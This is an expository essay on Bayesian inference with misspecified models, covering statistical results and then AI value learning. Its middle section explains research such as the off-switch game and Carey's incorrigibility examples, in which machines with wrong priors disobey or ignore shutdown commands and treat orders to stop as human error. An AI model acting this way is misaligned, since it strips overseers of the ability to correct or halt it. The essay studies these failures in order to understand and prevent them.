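With 1,000 tosses, 506 heads are enough to make the learner more than 99% sure of 0.6, though that count is unremarkable for a fair coin. The certainty isn't stable, because the odds return to even whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, and with a fair coin this keeps happening forever. Berk had already given an example in which the posterior never settles within the set of closest hypotheses. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

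A near tie behaves much like an exact tie for a long time. Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6. The learner must eventually favor 0.42, which is less wrong, but after 1,000 tosses it is more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such confidence in the worse hypothesis stays above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

The reason is that the better hypothesis's expected advantage grows in proportion to $n$, while the effect of chance grows with $\sqrt n$. After 1,000 tosses, the expected advantage of 0.42 is about 7.4 natural units of log odds, and chance typically moves the log odds by about 11.5. The advantage does not reach one standard deviation until about 2,400 tosses. This kind of false confidence needs rivals that err in opposite directions. If the learner compares 0.42 with 0.4, the expected advantage is the same 7.4 units, but chance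 moves the log odds by only about 1.3, because a chance excess of heads or tails helps or hurts both hypotheses almost equally.

### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring from DNA how species are related tend to give extremely high probabilities. The first such calculation used 739 DNA positions from five species of great apes. The resulting tree was biologically reasonable, but its posterior probability was 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that biologists often print only those below 100%. Some of these certainties must be false, because different models of how DNA changes can yield conflicting trees from the same data, as can different choices of which species to include.

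In a simpler version of the puzzle, researchers simulated DNA from a "star tree", in which three species split from their common ancestor at the same moment, and asked which pair is most closely related. The data contain no information on this. The probabilities of the three possible answers vary from dataset to dataset and sometimes strongly favour one, though most biologists would want each to be near one third.

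How the posterior behaves in a very large sample depends on whether the rival models, each with its best-fitting parameters, make the same predictions. Yang and Zhu illustrate this with a balance that has no bias. In one model the balance reads too low by some unknown amount, and in the other it reads too high. As data accumulate, both models' best estimates of the bias shrink to zero and the two become indistinguishable. If the measurement error variance in both models is also correct, the posterior probability of "too low" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That is unsatisfactory, but the probability falls below 1% or above 99% in only 2% of datasets. If the error variance in the models is one ninth of the true value, Yang and Zhu's formula implies that this happens in about 44% of large datasets. When the rivals are equally wrong and their best predictions differ, as with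 the two coin biases, the share approaches 100%.

With real species, one tree is correct, so the competing trees are not exactly tied. But every analysis relies on a simplified model of how DNA changes, which can leave the right tree and a wrong one almost equally far from the truth. Yang and Zhu suggest that this may be a major factor in the spurious certainties. The mathematics shows that the mechanism exists, but it is harder to determine how many published trees are nearly certain because of it, since nobody knows the true divergences.

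### Data with memory

Scientific observations usually depend on one another, unlike coin tosses. Shalizi extends Berk's result to such data by replacing the divergence per observation with its long-run average rate. Under certain conditions, the posterior density of each hypothesis shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence rate and the lowest rate in the class. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses then goes to zero unless the set contains hypotheses with divergence rates arbitrarily close to the lowest.

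Shalizi's running example is a process that prints ones in blocks of even length, separated by any number of zeros. The learner considers only models that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding symbols. None of these models can be right, because after a long enough run of ones, the symbols a model remembers don't show whether the count so far is odd or even. But models with longer memories come closer to the true process, so with a suitable prior the posterior moves towards longer and longer memories without settling on any one length.

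The theorem's conditions concern the prior and the data-generating process together. Shalizi writes that under misspecification it doesn't seem possible to guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone, at least with these techniques. This is a real limitation, because the learner has to choose its prior without knowing the process. The theorem also covers only learners whose actions don't change what they observe.

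### A good hypothesis that never wins

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that a misspecified learner may not end up with the best hypothesis it has, however much data it sees, even though Berk's theorem might suggest that it would. The learner in the paper predicts a yes-or-no label and has infinitely many classifiers to choose from, each of which repeats the value of its own yes-or-no feature.

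Suppose, for example, that one good classifier is wrong 20% of the time and all the others are wrong 30% of the time. Every bad classifier is right on the easy cases, which make up 40% of the total. On the other 60%, the hard cases, each bad classifier is right or wrong at random, independently of the others. To use Bayes' rule, the learner has to turn the classifiers into world models. It does this in a standard way, by assuming that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every case. This assumption is false for the bad classifiers, which make errors only on the hard cases, and no hypothesis in the resulting class is true.

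After 1,000 cases, the good classifier has made about 200 errors and has a log loss of about 722 bits. Somewhere in the infinite list, a bad classifier fits the data perfectly because it got all 600 or so hard cases right by luck. The learner would have to go through about $2^{600}$ classifiers to find one like this, but if the prior falls off slowly, roughly as $1/k$ for the $k$-th classifier, its prior penalty is only a little over 600 bits. The bad classifier is then far more probable than the good one, yet it is wrong on 30% of new cases. With more data, a different classifier will be the lucky one, and its margin over the good classifier will be larger. Giving the good classifier a prior of 99.9% would not help, since this adds only about 10 bits to each other classifier's penalty.

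Grünwald and Langford show that the gap in error rates can approach 16 percentage points when the best classifier errs 20% of the time. This holds for the single most probable classifier and, with a slight change to the hard cases, for the weighted vote of the whole posterior. The mixture bound from the first section limits the damage, because each wrong vote adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's log loss. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, the bound keeps the long-run average error of the Bayesian vote below about 29%, while their construction can push it to about 14%.

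The example is contrived, and small changes defuse it. A finite list of classifiers would restore convergence. If the prior falls as $1/k^2$, the construction fails when the best classifier errs 20% of the time, although it still works at 5%. What makes the result hard to dismiss is that another rule succeeds with the same prior and the same data. That rule adds to each classifier's observed error rate an allowance that grows with its prior penalty, and picks the lowest total:

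$$\text{observed error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c))+\ln n}{2n}} .$$

Here $P(c)$ is the classifier's prior probability. After 1,000 cases, the lucky classifier scores about 0.46. If the good classifier has a prior of one half, it scores about 0.26, so this rule selects it.

### The same failure in ordinary regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the problem in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other variables plus random noise. In their main experiment, the learner has 50 candidate variables and doesn't know how many matter. The quantity is in fact 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner's models all assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but the variance is 1/20 at ordinary data points and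 zero at "easy" ones, where every variable and the quantity itself are exactly zero. A coin toss decides which kind each point is.

The class contains an excellent hypothesis, with the correct four variables, weights and average variance of 1/40. It is the closest in the class to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Standard Bayesian learning nevertheless put most of its posterior on models with many superfluous variables. Its predictions were poor, and much worse than its posterior implied. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and recovery took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points and made the noise uniform, the same learner did very well with both 50 and 100 variables.

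Each model assumes a single noise variance, but a mixture of models can imitate noise that varies from point to point. A model with many variables can fit some of the noise, so its estimated variance is small and its predictions are very sharp at the easy points, where uncertainty about the weights has no effect. At other points, that uncertainty spreads out the mixture's predictions. As a result, the mixture has lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 observations was so large that the learner's own prior gave it a probability below $e^{-30}$. The learner therefore does well on log loss, the measure that Bayes' rule rewards, even though it estimates the quantity itself badly.

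These results come from simulations, with data that Grünwald and van Ommen describe as "evilly chosen". The comparison between 50 and 100 variables suggests that a learner with infinitely many would never recover, but the simulations don't prove it. Several standard alternatives to Bayesian methods for choosing the number of variables, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems. The first version of the paper (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) left open whether anything similar happens with real data. By 2017 they cited preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found a similar problem in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution measurements.

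### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to give the data less weight. A learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1 goes into Bayes' rule as an exponent on the likelihood:

$$P_\eta(H\mid D)\;\propto\;P(H)\,P(D\mid H)^{\eta}.$$

The result is often called a tempered posterior. At $\eta=1$ it is the ordinary posterior, and at $\eta=0$ it stays at the prior. At $\eta=1/2$, each bit of evidence counts as half a bit. In the classification example, the good classifier's loss of 722 bits then counts as 361, while the lucky rival's prior penalty stays at about 600. The good classifier therefore beats that rival, as well as the rivals that were only partly lucky.

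Grünwald and van Ommen also give a more general argument. For each hypothesis, they multiply the true distribution by the likelihood ratio between that hypothesis and the one closest to the truth, raised to the power $\eta$. For the closest hypothesis this ratio is 1, so the product is the true distribution. If $\eta$ is small enough, each of the other products has a total probability of at most 1, and the products can serve as hypotheses in a new class. The true distribution cancels in Bayes' rule, so the ordinary posterior over the new class equals the tempered posterior over the old one. The new class contains the true distribution, so the usual consistency theorems apply to it.

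The right value of $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Bayesian methods fail at this because they favor values that give the mixture a low log loss, and that low loss is what causes the problem. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order for each value of $\eta$ on a grid. At every step it computes the average loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior, and it then picks the value with the lowest total. Hypercompression can't lower this loss, because it is computed for single hypotheses rather than for the mixture. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and almost as well when they were right.

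The main drawback of tempering is slower learning. The tempered posterior converges on the best hypothesis at a rate proportional to $\eta$, so a learner with $\eta=1/4$ may need about four times as many observations. Searching for $\eta$ also adds computation, because the algorithm needs a new posterior for each candidate value at every observation, and the grid in these experiments had 25 values. A learner that cares only about log loss is also worse off with tempering, because standard Bayes already does well on that measure.

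A lower learning rate doesn't help the coin learner who must choose between 0.4 and 0.6 either. With $\eta=1/4$, the log odds still follow a random walk, and the learner is as falsely certain after 16,000 tosses as it was after 1,000 at the ordinary rate. The "bagged posteriors" of Huggins and Miller, recommended in a comment on the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), work better. They average the posteriors from many resampled copies of the data. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior favours 0.6 by about 11 million to 1, while the bagged posterior gives it a probability of about 90%. That is still too high, because 0.6 is no closer to the truth than 0.4, but it is far less dangerous than near-certainty.

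### When a wrong model does no harm

A false model is harmless if the posterior converges to the closest hypothesis and that hypothesis leads to good decisions. Linear regression often meets both conditions. Among linear models with constant noise, the one closest to the truth in divergence also has the smallest average squared error, and its noise variance equals that error even if the real noise varies from point to point. Ignoring this variation does no harm to someone who needs only good predictions on average, but it would mislead someone who needs to know the chance of a large error at a particular point. In the experiment above, the closest hypothesis gives a variance of 1/40 everywhere, while the true variance is 0 at half the points and 1/20 at the others.

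The coin learner that is sure of 0.4 is in a similar position. It buys tickets on tails at 45p, as would someone who knew the coin was fair. At 55p it still buys them, and loses money. Its belief is equally false at both prices, but the error changes its decision only at 55p.

Enlarging the hypothesis class does not always help. Grünwald and Langford consider adding every mixture of the original hypotheses, which would make the posterior converge. But they point out that the mixture closest to the truth may classify worse than the best original classifier, so the learner could converge on the worse classifier.

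Divergence is an average over everything the model predicts, so rare events contribute little to it even when they matter most. Suppose two models of a pump each predict a daily sensor reading and whether the pump will fail that day. The true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The first model predicts the readings perfectly but puts the chance of failure at 1 in a million, which adds only about 0.0085 bits a day to its divergence. The second has the right failure rate, but its errors on the readings add 0.02 bits a day. After ten years of data, including three or four failures, a learner that began with even odds can expect to favour the first model by about 4 trillion to 1.

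## Learners that are wrong about what people want

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs beliefs about that person's goals as well as about how the world works. It can start with a prior over the goals people might have and update it based on what the person does and says. If the prior is bad, the machine may predict the results of its actions perfectly and still do something the person would have forbidden. It may also misread an attempt to stop it, because it interprets orders using the same prior.

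### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering a single act. The person it works for knows what the act is worth to them, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to produce as much value for the person as it can.

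Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting has an expected value of +6, because the person allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The table compares this robot with two overconfident ones.

| Robot's probability that the act is bad | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of acting at once | −2 | 9.97 | 10 |
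| Expected value of switching itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of waiting | 6 | 9.99 | 10 |

If the prior leaves out the bad case, the robot expects 10 whether it waits or not, so any penalty for waiting, however small, makes it act. Giving the bad case a probability of 0.001 helps only a little, since a penalty of 0.03 is still enough to make the robot act. If the true probability of the bad case is 0.4, either robot gives up 8 units of expected value to avoid a penalty of a few hundredths.

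Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who always decides correctly. If waiting is free, its advantage over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\},$$

where $U$ is the value of the act and the robot's beliefs supply the probabilities. The first term is the gain over switching off and the second is the gain over acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. It is never negative, and it is positive exactly when the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

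People make mistakes, and a robot should sometimes allow for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot treats a competent adult much like the toddler. If the person in the example gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the robot expects to do better by waiting only if it gives the bad case a probability above about 2.6%. Below that, it bypasses the person even if the delay itself does no harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

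Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that too much uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

### A robot that can ignore the order

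In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept the person's decision. Suppose instead that it can choose whether to obey an order to stop. It starts with a 0.1% probability that the act is bad and believes that the person errs 5% of the time. The order multiplies the odds that the act is bad by 19, which raises the probability to about 1.9%. The act still has an expected value of about 9.4, so the robot goes ahead. If the person's errors are independent, it would take three orders to stop it. A robot that gives the bad case zero probability would never stop, because it would attribute every order to human error.

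Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses machines that are wrong about what people want. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Carey points out that the reassuring theorems about CIRL assume the machine has the correct posterior over the person's goals. If its prior or reward function contains an error, its posterior is also wrong and need not converge on the truth. In his worked examples, the reward function has a sign error that the machine doesn't know about, and the machine learns from the person as intended but still ignores the command to shut down. Carey writes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem with only trivial changes to the examples.

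Carey's result doesn't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, since he shows what can happen when a condition of their theorem fails. His games are small and he chose the payoffs to make the failure serious, so they don't show how common it would be. Even if the failure is rare, it matters because people want a shutdown button for the cases in which the rest of the design has failed, and a button that works only if the prior is right is least reliable in those cases. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module and a machine that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. The second requirement is harder to meet. In one of his games the machine must obey the shutdown command, so it takes a route on which nobody can give it.

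### Missing and superfluous features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to find which errors in a robot's model make it disobey too often. At each step, a simulated person orders the robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten numerical features, drawn at random, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. The robot sees the features but has to estimate the weights from the orders. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the person ordered it. The person is "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that they order an action is proportional to $e^{v/2}$, where $v$ is its value.

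When the robot has the right features, some disobedience is useful. The person's mistakes average out over many orders, and the robot eventually obeys only when the order is the best action. Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian robot with a correct model does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

They then gave the robot too many or too few features. With extra features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and it still reached the greatest possible advantage over a robot that always obeyed. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

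The difference comes from the hypothesis class. A robot with superfluous features can still find the truth by giving them weights of zero, but if the robot is missing features, all its hypotheses are false, and more orders only bring it closer to the least wrong one, as in Berk's theorem. Suppose a passenger tells a car to take a slower, smoother road because a child is asleep. If the car has no feature for smoothness, it interprets the order as a mistake about speed and takes the faster road.

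A wrong belief about how often the person errs makes no difference to a robot that ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. The probability of the orders depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise, so a wrong noise level multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal Bayesian robot's prior has a fixed scale, however, so a wrong noise level changes how much that robot relies on the orders relative to its prior.

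Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. The robot that ignores its prior should obey the first order it receives, unless no weights would make the ordered action best. So it obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had come first. If too many orders fail this check, the robot concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

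The test can't detect every fault. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time. The simulations are also easier for the robot than reality, because the features are independent of one another and the person's mistakes follow the formula the robot assumes.

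### Behaviour does not determine goals

A learner can remain uncertain about what a person wants even when the person chooses nearly perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a learner that has two candidates for a person's goal and sees the person take an action that is optimal under both. The probability the learner assigns to the true goal then stays below 1, however rational the person is. For example, someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee may both start by fetching a mug. If that is the only best first step for either goal, seeing it doesn't change the learner's odds between them. The learner can wait to see what goes into the mug, but this works only because it knows roughly how people pursue their goals.

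Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the learner lacks that knowledge. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour. The paper assumes the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

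Every reward function fits this behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. The table shows four reward-planner pairs that fit perfectly.

| Reward function | Planner | What a learner would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | The person wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | The person never makes a mistake |
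| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Everything the person does is a mistake |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | The true planner, which first reverses the sign of any reward it receives | The person wants the opposite of what they really want |

The second pair implies that a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants each relapse as much as each attempt to stop. A machine that accepted the third would try to prevent whatever the person chose to do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible. If every reward function fits the person's behavior, the machine cannot rule that one out.

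Learners usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple hypotheses, which here means those that a short computer program can generate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. A program that generates any fitting pair also gives the behaviour after one more step, running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the first three pairs in the table is just the behaviour plus a few lines of code. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $c$ is a small constant,

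$$K(\text{absurd pair})\;\le\;K(\text{behaviour})+c\;\le\;K(\text{any fitting pair})+2c .$$

The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. The argument also assumes that a reasonable pair, one that people would accept as a description of someone's goals and failings, is much more complex. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same conduct differently, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational. They call this premise a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable". If it is right and the extra information takes 100 bits, the prior favours an absurd pair by about $10^{30}$ to 1. No observed behaviour can change those odds, because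 the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reversed pair is comparable in complexity to the true pair. The reversed pair is less of a threat than this suggests, because a small difference in program length makes a large difference in prior probability. If the two sign reversals add ten bits to the program, the true pair is 1,024 times as probable under the prior.

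Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable. They also consider penalties for slow programs and argue that these don't rule out absurd pairs either.

A more serious objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine that had these assumptions could also choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. This seems the right reading, and it makes the result less bleak than the title suggests. Inferring goals remains possible, but the prior has to contain something about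 people that the machine could not have learned from their behaviour alone.

Richer data can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards suggest that she will win, but his confidence suggests that he will. She stays in the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. These goals are opposites, but her choice fits both. Inspecting her decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, but only to someone who knew which part of the procedure represents the cards. Identifying that part in a human brain requires further assumptions.

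### How accurate the assumptions must be

Any usable assumption about human rationality will be partly false, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour, and Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare its standard assumptions. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes noisy rationality tolerates much more error. If it needs only to identify the best course of action, the person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, provided that the best actions are the most frequent and no action has probability zero. If it needs to rank every course of action correctly, it can be wrong only about the noise level.

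Errors about how much the person discounts the future are more dangerous. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct results, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where their rankings are exact opposites. However small the error in the discount factor, they cannot guarantee a bound on this distance smaller than 0.5, which they describe as very large.

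A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner assumes that a reward one step later is worth 0.99 as much, while the person's true factor is 0.98. Take any reward function $R$ and any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, define

$$R'=R+0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=R+\big[0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the additions to $R$ cancel along every path, except for an amount fixed by the starting point. The learner therefore predicts the same behaviour from $R$ and $R'$, so it can't distinguish them. With the true factor of 0.98, only the part in brackets cancels. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 for one state and 0 for the rest, $R'$ contains a bonus of 10 for every arrival in that state, which the person never wanted. If the other rewards are around 1, a machine that planned with $R'$ and the true factor could spend its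 time returning there. Published estimates of human discount rates vary by much more than the difference between these two factors.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can mislead the learner just as much. Suppose a noisily rational person slightly prefers one of two options and picks it 50.25% of the time. If the learner records 49.75%, it infers the opposite preference. The person loses little from this mistake, but the distance measure doesn't depend on the strength of a preference, so the reversal counts as a complete error.

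These are worst-case results, and a learner does not have to pick the worst of the reward functions that fit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors, but a more accurate model reduced them. They also report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of human behaviour from data and had significant practical difficulties. A prior that excluded large hidden bonuses would rule out the example above, but Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions helps only if the person's true reward function is still among them.

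## When the learner's own actions produce its evidence

The machines in the previous section learned from someone else's behaviour. A learner that acts also learns from the results of its own actions, so its beliefs partly determine what evidence it sees next. For example, a manager who distrusts an assistant gives the assistant little to do, and so learns little about what the assistant could have done. The theorems of Berk and Shalizi don't cover such cases.

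If the learner holds a false belief that it can't revise, its actions may produce evidence that pushes its other beliefs further from the truth. Even a learner that has the truth among its hypotheses can fail, because its prior may keep it from ever trying the one action that would expose its mistake.

### How overconfidence spoils a correct belief

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is. In each period the agent takes an action and sees its output, which depends on the action, its ability, chance, and outside circumstances it doesn't know. The best action depends on those circumstances. The agent could be a manager deciding how much work to give a teammate of unknown talent, or a government deciding how strictly to police drugs.

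In one version of the model, average output is

$$\text{output}=\text{ability}+\text{circumstances}-L(\text{action}-\text{circumstances}),$$

where $L$ is the loss from an action that doesn't suit the circumstances. Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth loss whose slope always stays below 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that the agent loses 0.8 for each unit of error in its action. True ability and true circumstances are both 0, so the best action is 0 and gives an average output of 0. The agent is certain that its ability is 1. Its initial belief about the circumstances is correct on average, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

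The agent begins with the best action, which is 0. It expects an average output of 1 and gets 0. Because it can't doubt its ability, it decides that the circumstances are worse than it thought. The value that would explain the output is −0.56, since 1 − 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.56 = 0. If the agent had to keep its action at 0, its belief would stay at −0.56 and do no harm.

But an agent that is free to choose now moves its action to −0.56. It expects an output of 0.44 and gets −0.44, because the new action is worse than the old one. It again attributes the shortfall to the circumstances and lowers its estimate to −1.05. If it always waits for its belief to settle before it changes its action, its next estimates are −1.49 and −1.88, and after ten changes it has reached −3.46. The estimates approach −5, where the agent expects an output of −4 and gets that output, so it has no reason to revise its estimate.

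An agent that underrates its ability by 1 does much better. It expects −1, gets 0 and concludes that the circumstances are good. If it overshoots, its output falls, and it concludes that the circumstances are worse than it thought. Poor results therefore correct its error, whereas they reinforce the overconfident agent's. The underconfident agent settles on 0.56 and loses only 0.44 per period.

The table gives the long-run results for different losses. The first two columns of results are for an agent that overrates its ability by 1.

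| Loss per unit of error in the action | Error in belief if the action stays at its best value | Error in belief if the agent chooses its action | Cost per period of overconfidence | Cost per period of equal underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 9 | 0.47 |

Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of output functions, an overconfident agent learns worse when its mistakes do more damage, though one might expect the opposite. More damaging mistakes produce worse results, and the agent needs a gloomier view of the circumstances to explain them.

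Manzoni and Barsoux describe a similar spiral in management, which they call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A subordinate falls short of expectations, so the manager tightens control and assigns duller work. The subordinate loses motivation and performs worse, and the manager tightens control further. Such cases illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how often a manager's overconfidence starts the spiral.

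### A belief that confirms itself

Heidhues and colleagues call a belief stable if the action it recommends produces, on average, exactly the output it predicts. They adapt this from the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016 for players whose models of a game are wrong. For a single learner, such an equilibrium is an action $e^*$ and a belief $\pi^*$ that satisfy two conditions:

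$$e^*\ \text{maximises expected payoff under}\ \pi^*,\qquad \pi^*\ \text{puts probability 1 on}\ \arg\min_\theta K(e^*,\theta).$$

Here $K(e^*,\theta)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth when the learner takes action $e^*$. The belief therefore settles on the least wrong hypotheses, as in Berk's theorem, but which ones are least wrong depends on the learner's action. In the example, −0.56 best explains the results of action 0, and −5 best explains those of action −5.

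A learner may never reach an equilibrium, so convergence needs a separate proof. In the worked example, whatever action the agent repeats, the value that best fits the results lies between −5 and −0.56, so in the long run its beliefs and actions must stay in that range. For actions in that range, the best-fitting value lies between −5 and −1.05, which confines its beliefs and actions further, and so on until only −5 is left. Heidhues and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that the agent reaches its stable belief with probability 1. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the best action doesn't rise with ability and that the agent cares only about its current output. If output is linear in the circumstances, the result also holds for a far-sighted agent that values information. Nyarko (1991) gave an example in which a misspecified agent's beliefs never settle, so models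 of this kind don't always converge.

The coin learner who had to choose between 0.4 and 0.7 could have found its mistake by checking whether either hypothesis could plausibly have produced the data. The overconfident agent would not find its mistake even with a more demanding check, in which it went through an infinite record and subtracted the output its final belief predicts from the output it got each time. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the differences would have exactly the distribution the agent expects of random noise, because its final belief predicts average output correctly.

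This depends on the agent's actions settling down. Suppose someone makes the agent try action 0 every so often. It expects an output of 1 − 5 − 4 = −8 and gets 0. No single value of the circumstances can explain both this result and the results of its usual action. But the agent would never choose this test, because it expects action 0 to produce 4 less output than its usual action. Heidhues and colleagues note that a subtler test, based on how quickly the belief converged, might also reveal the problem, though they doubt that many people would use it.

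### Errors that cancel, and good tasks abandoned

The same overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and circumstances matter only through their combined effect. Suppose output depends on how hard the agent works and on the total talent of its team. An agent that overrates itself by 1 comes to underrate its teammates by 1, so it gets the total right and chooses the right amount of effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that the agent is protected because its data can't separate its own talent from its teammates', which statisticians would usually regard as an obstacle. They also show that, in a precise sense, only problems equivalent to this one guarantee optimal long-run behaviour however large the agent's mistake about its ability.

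If the agent can quit, overconfidence may make it give up too soon. Suppose another task guarantees −1 per period. A realistic agent stays with the original task, which gives it an average of 0. The overconfident agent also stays at first, because it expects 1. But as its view of the circumstances worsens, it expects less, and it leaves once its estimate of the circumstances falls below −2. After that, it learns nothing more about the original task. Economists more often associate overconfidence with persisting too long. Heidhues and colleagues had no direct evidence that it also makes people quit good tasks, although they point out that overconfident chief executives are known for mergers and other new ventures.

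### Misguided learning in the laboratory

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men, most of them students, at the University of Bonn. They invited only men because earlier research had found men more overconfident than women. The participants took an intelligence test and, a week later, made choices that revealed where they thought they ranked. By this measure, 79 overrated themselves, 79 underrated themselves and 13 were right. Those who overrated themselves did so by about 30 percentiles on average.

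Each participant then had four guesses at a whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a payoff that rose with the number and with his true rank in the test, and fell with the distance between his guess and the number. He was told to start with 0. He also had tables that showed which combinations of number and rank fitted the payoff, so he could conclude that he had ranked lower than he thought. In three of the six rounds, the payoff he saw always reflected his latest guess. In the other three, the control rounds, it reflected only his first guess, so his later guesses couldn't generate misleading evidence.

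| Average error | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback each time | 3.7 too low | 4.2 too low | 4.5 too low |
| Overconfident, control rounds | 3.1 too low | 2.7 too low | 2.7 too low |
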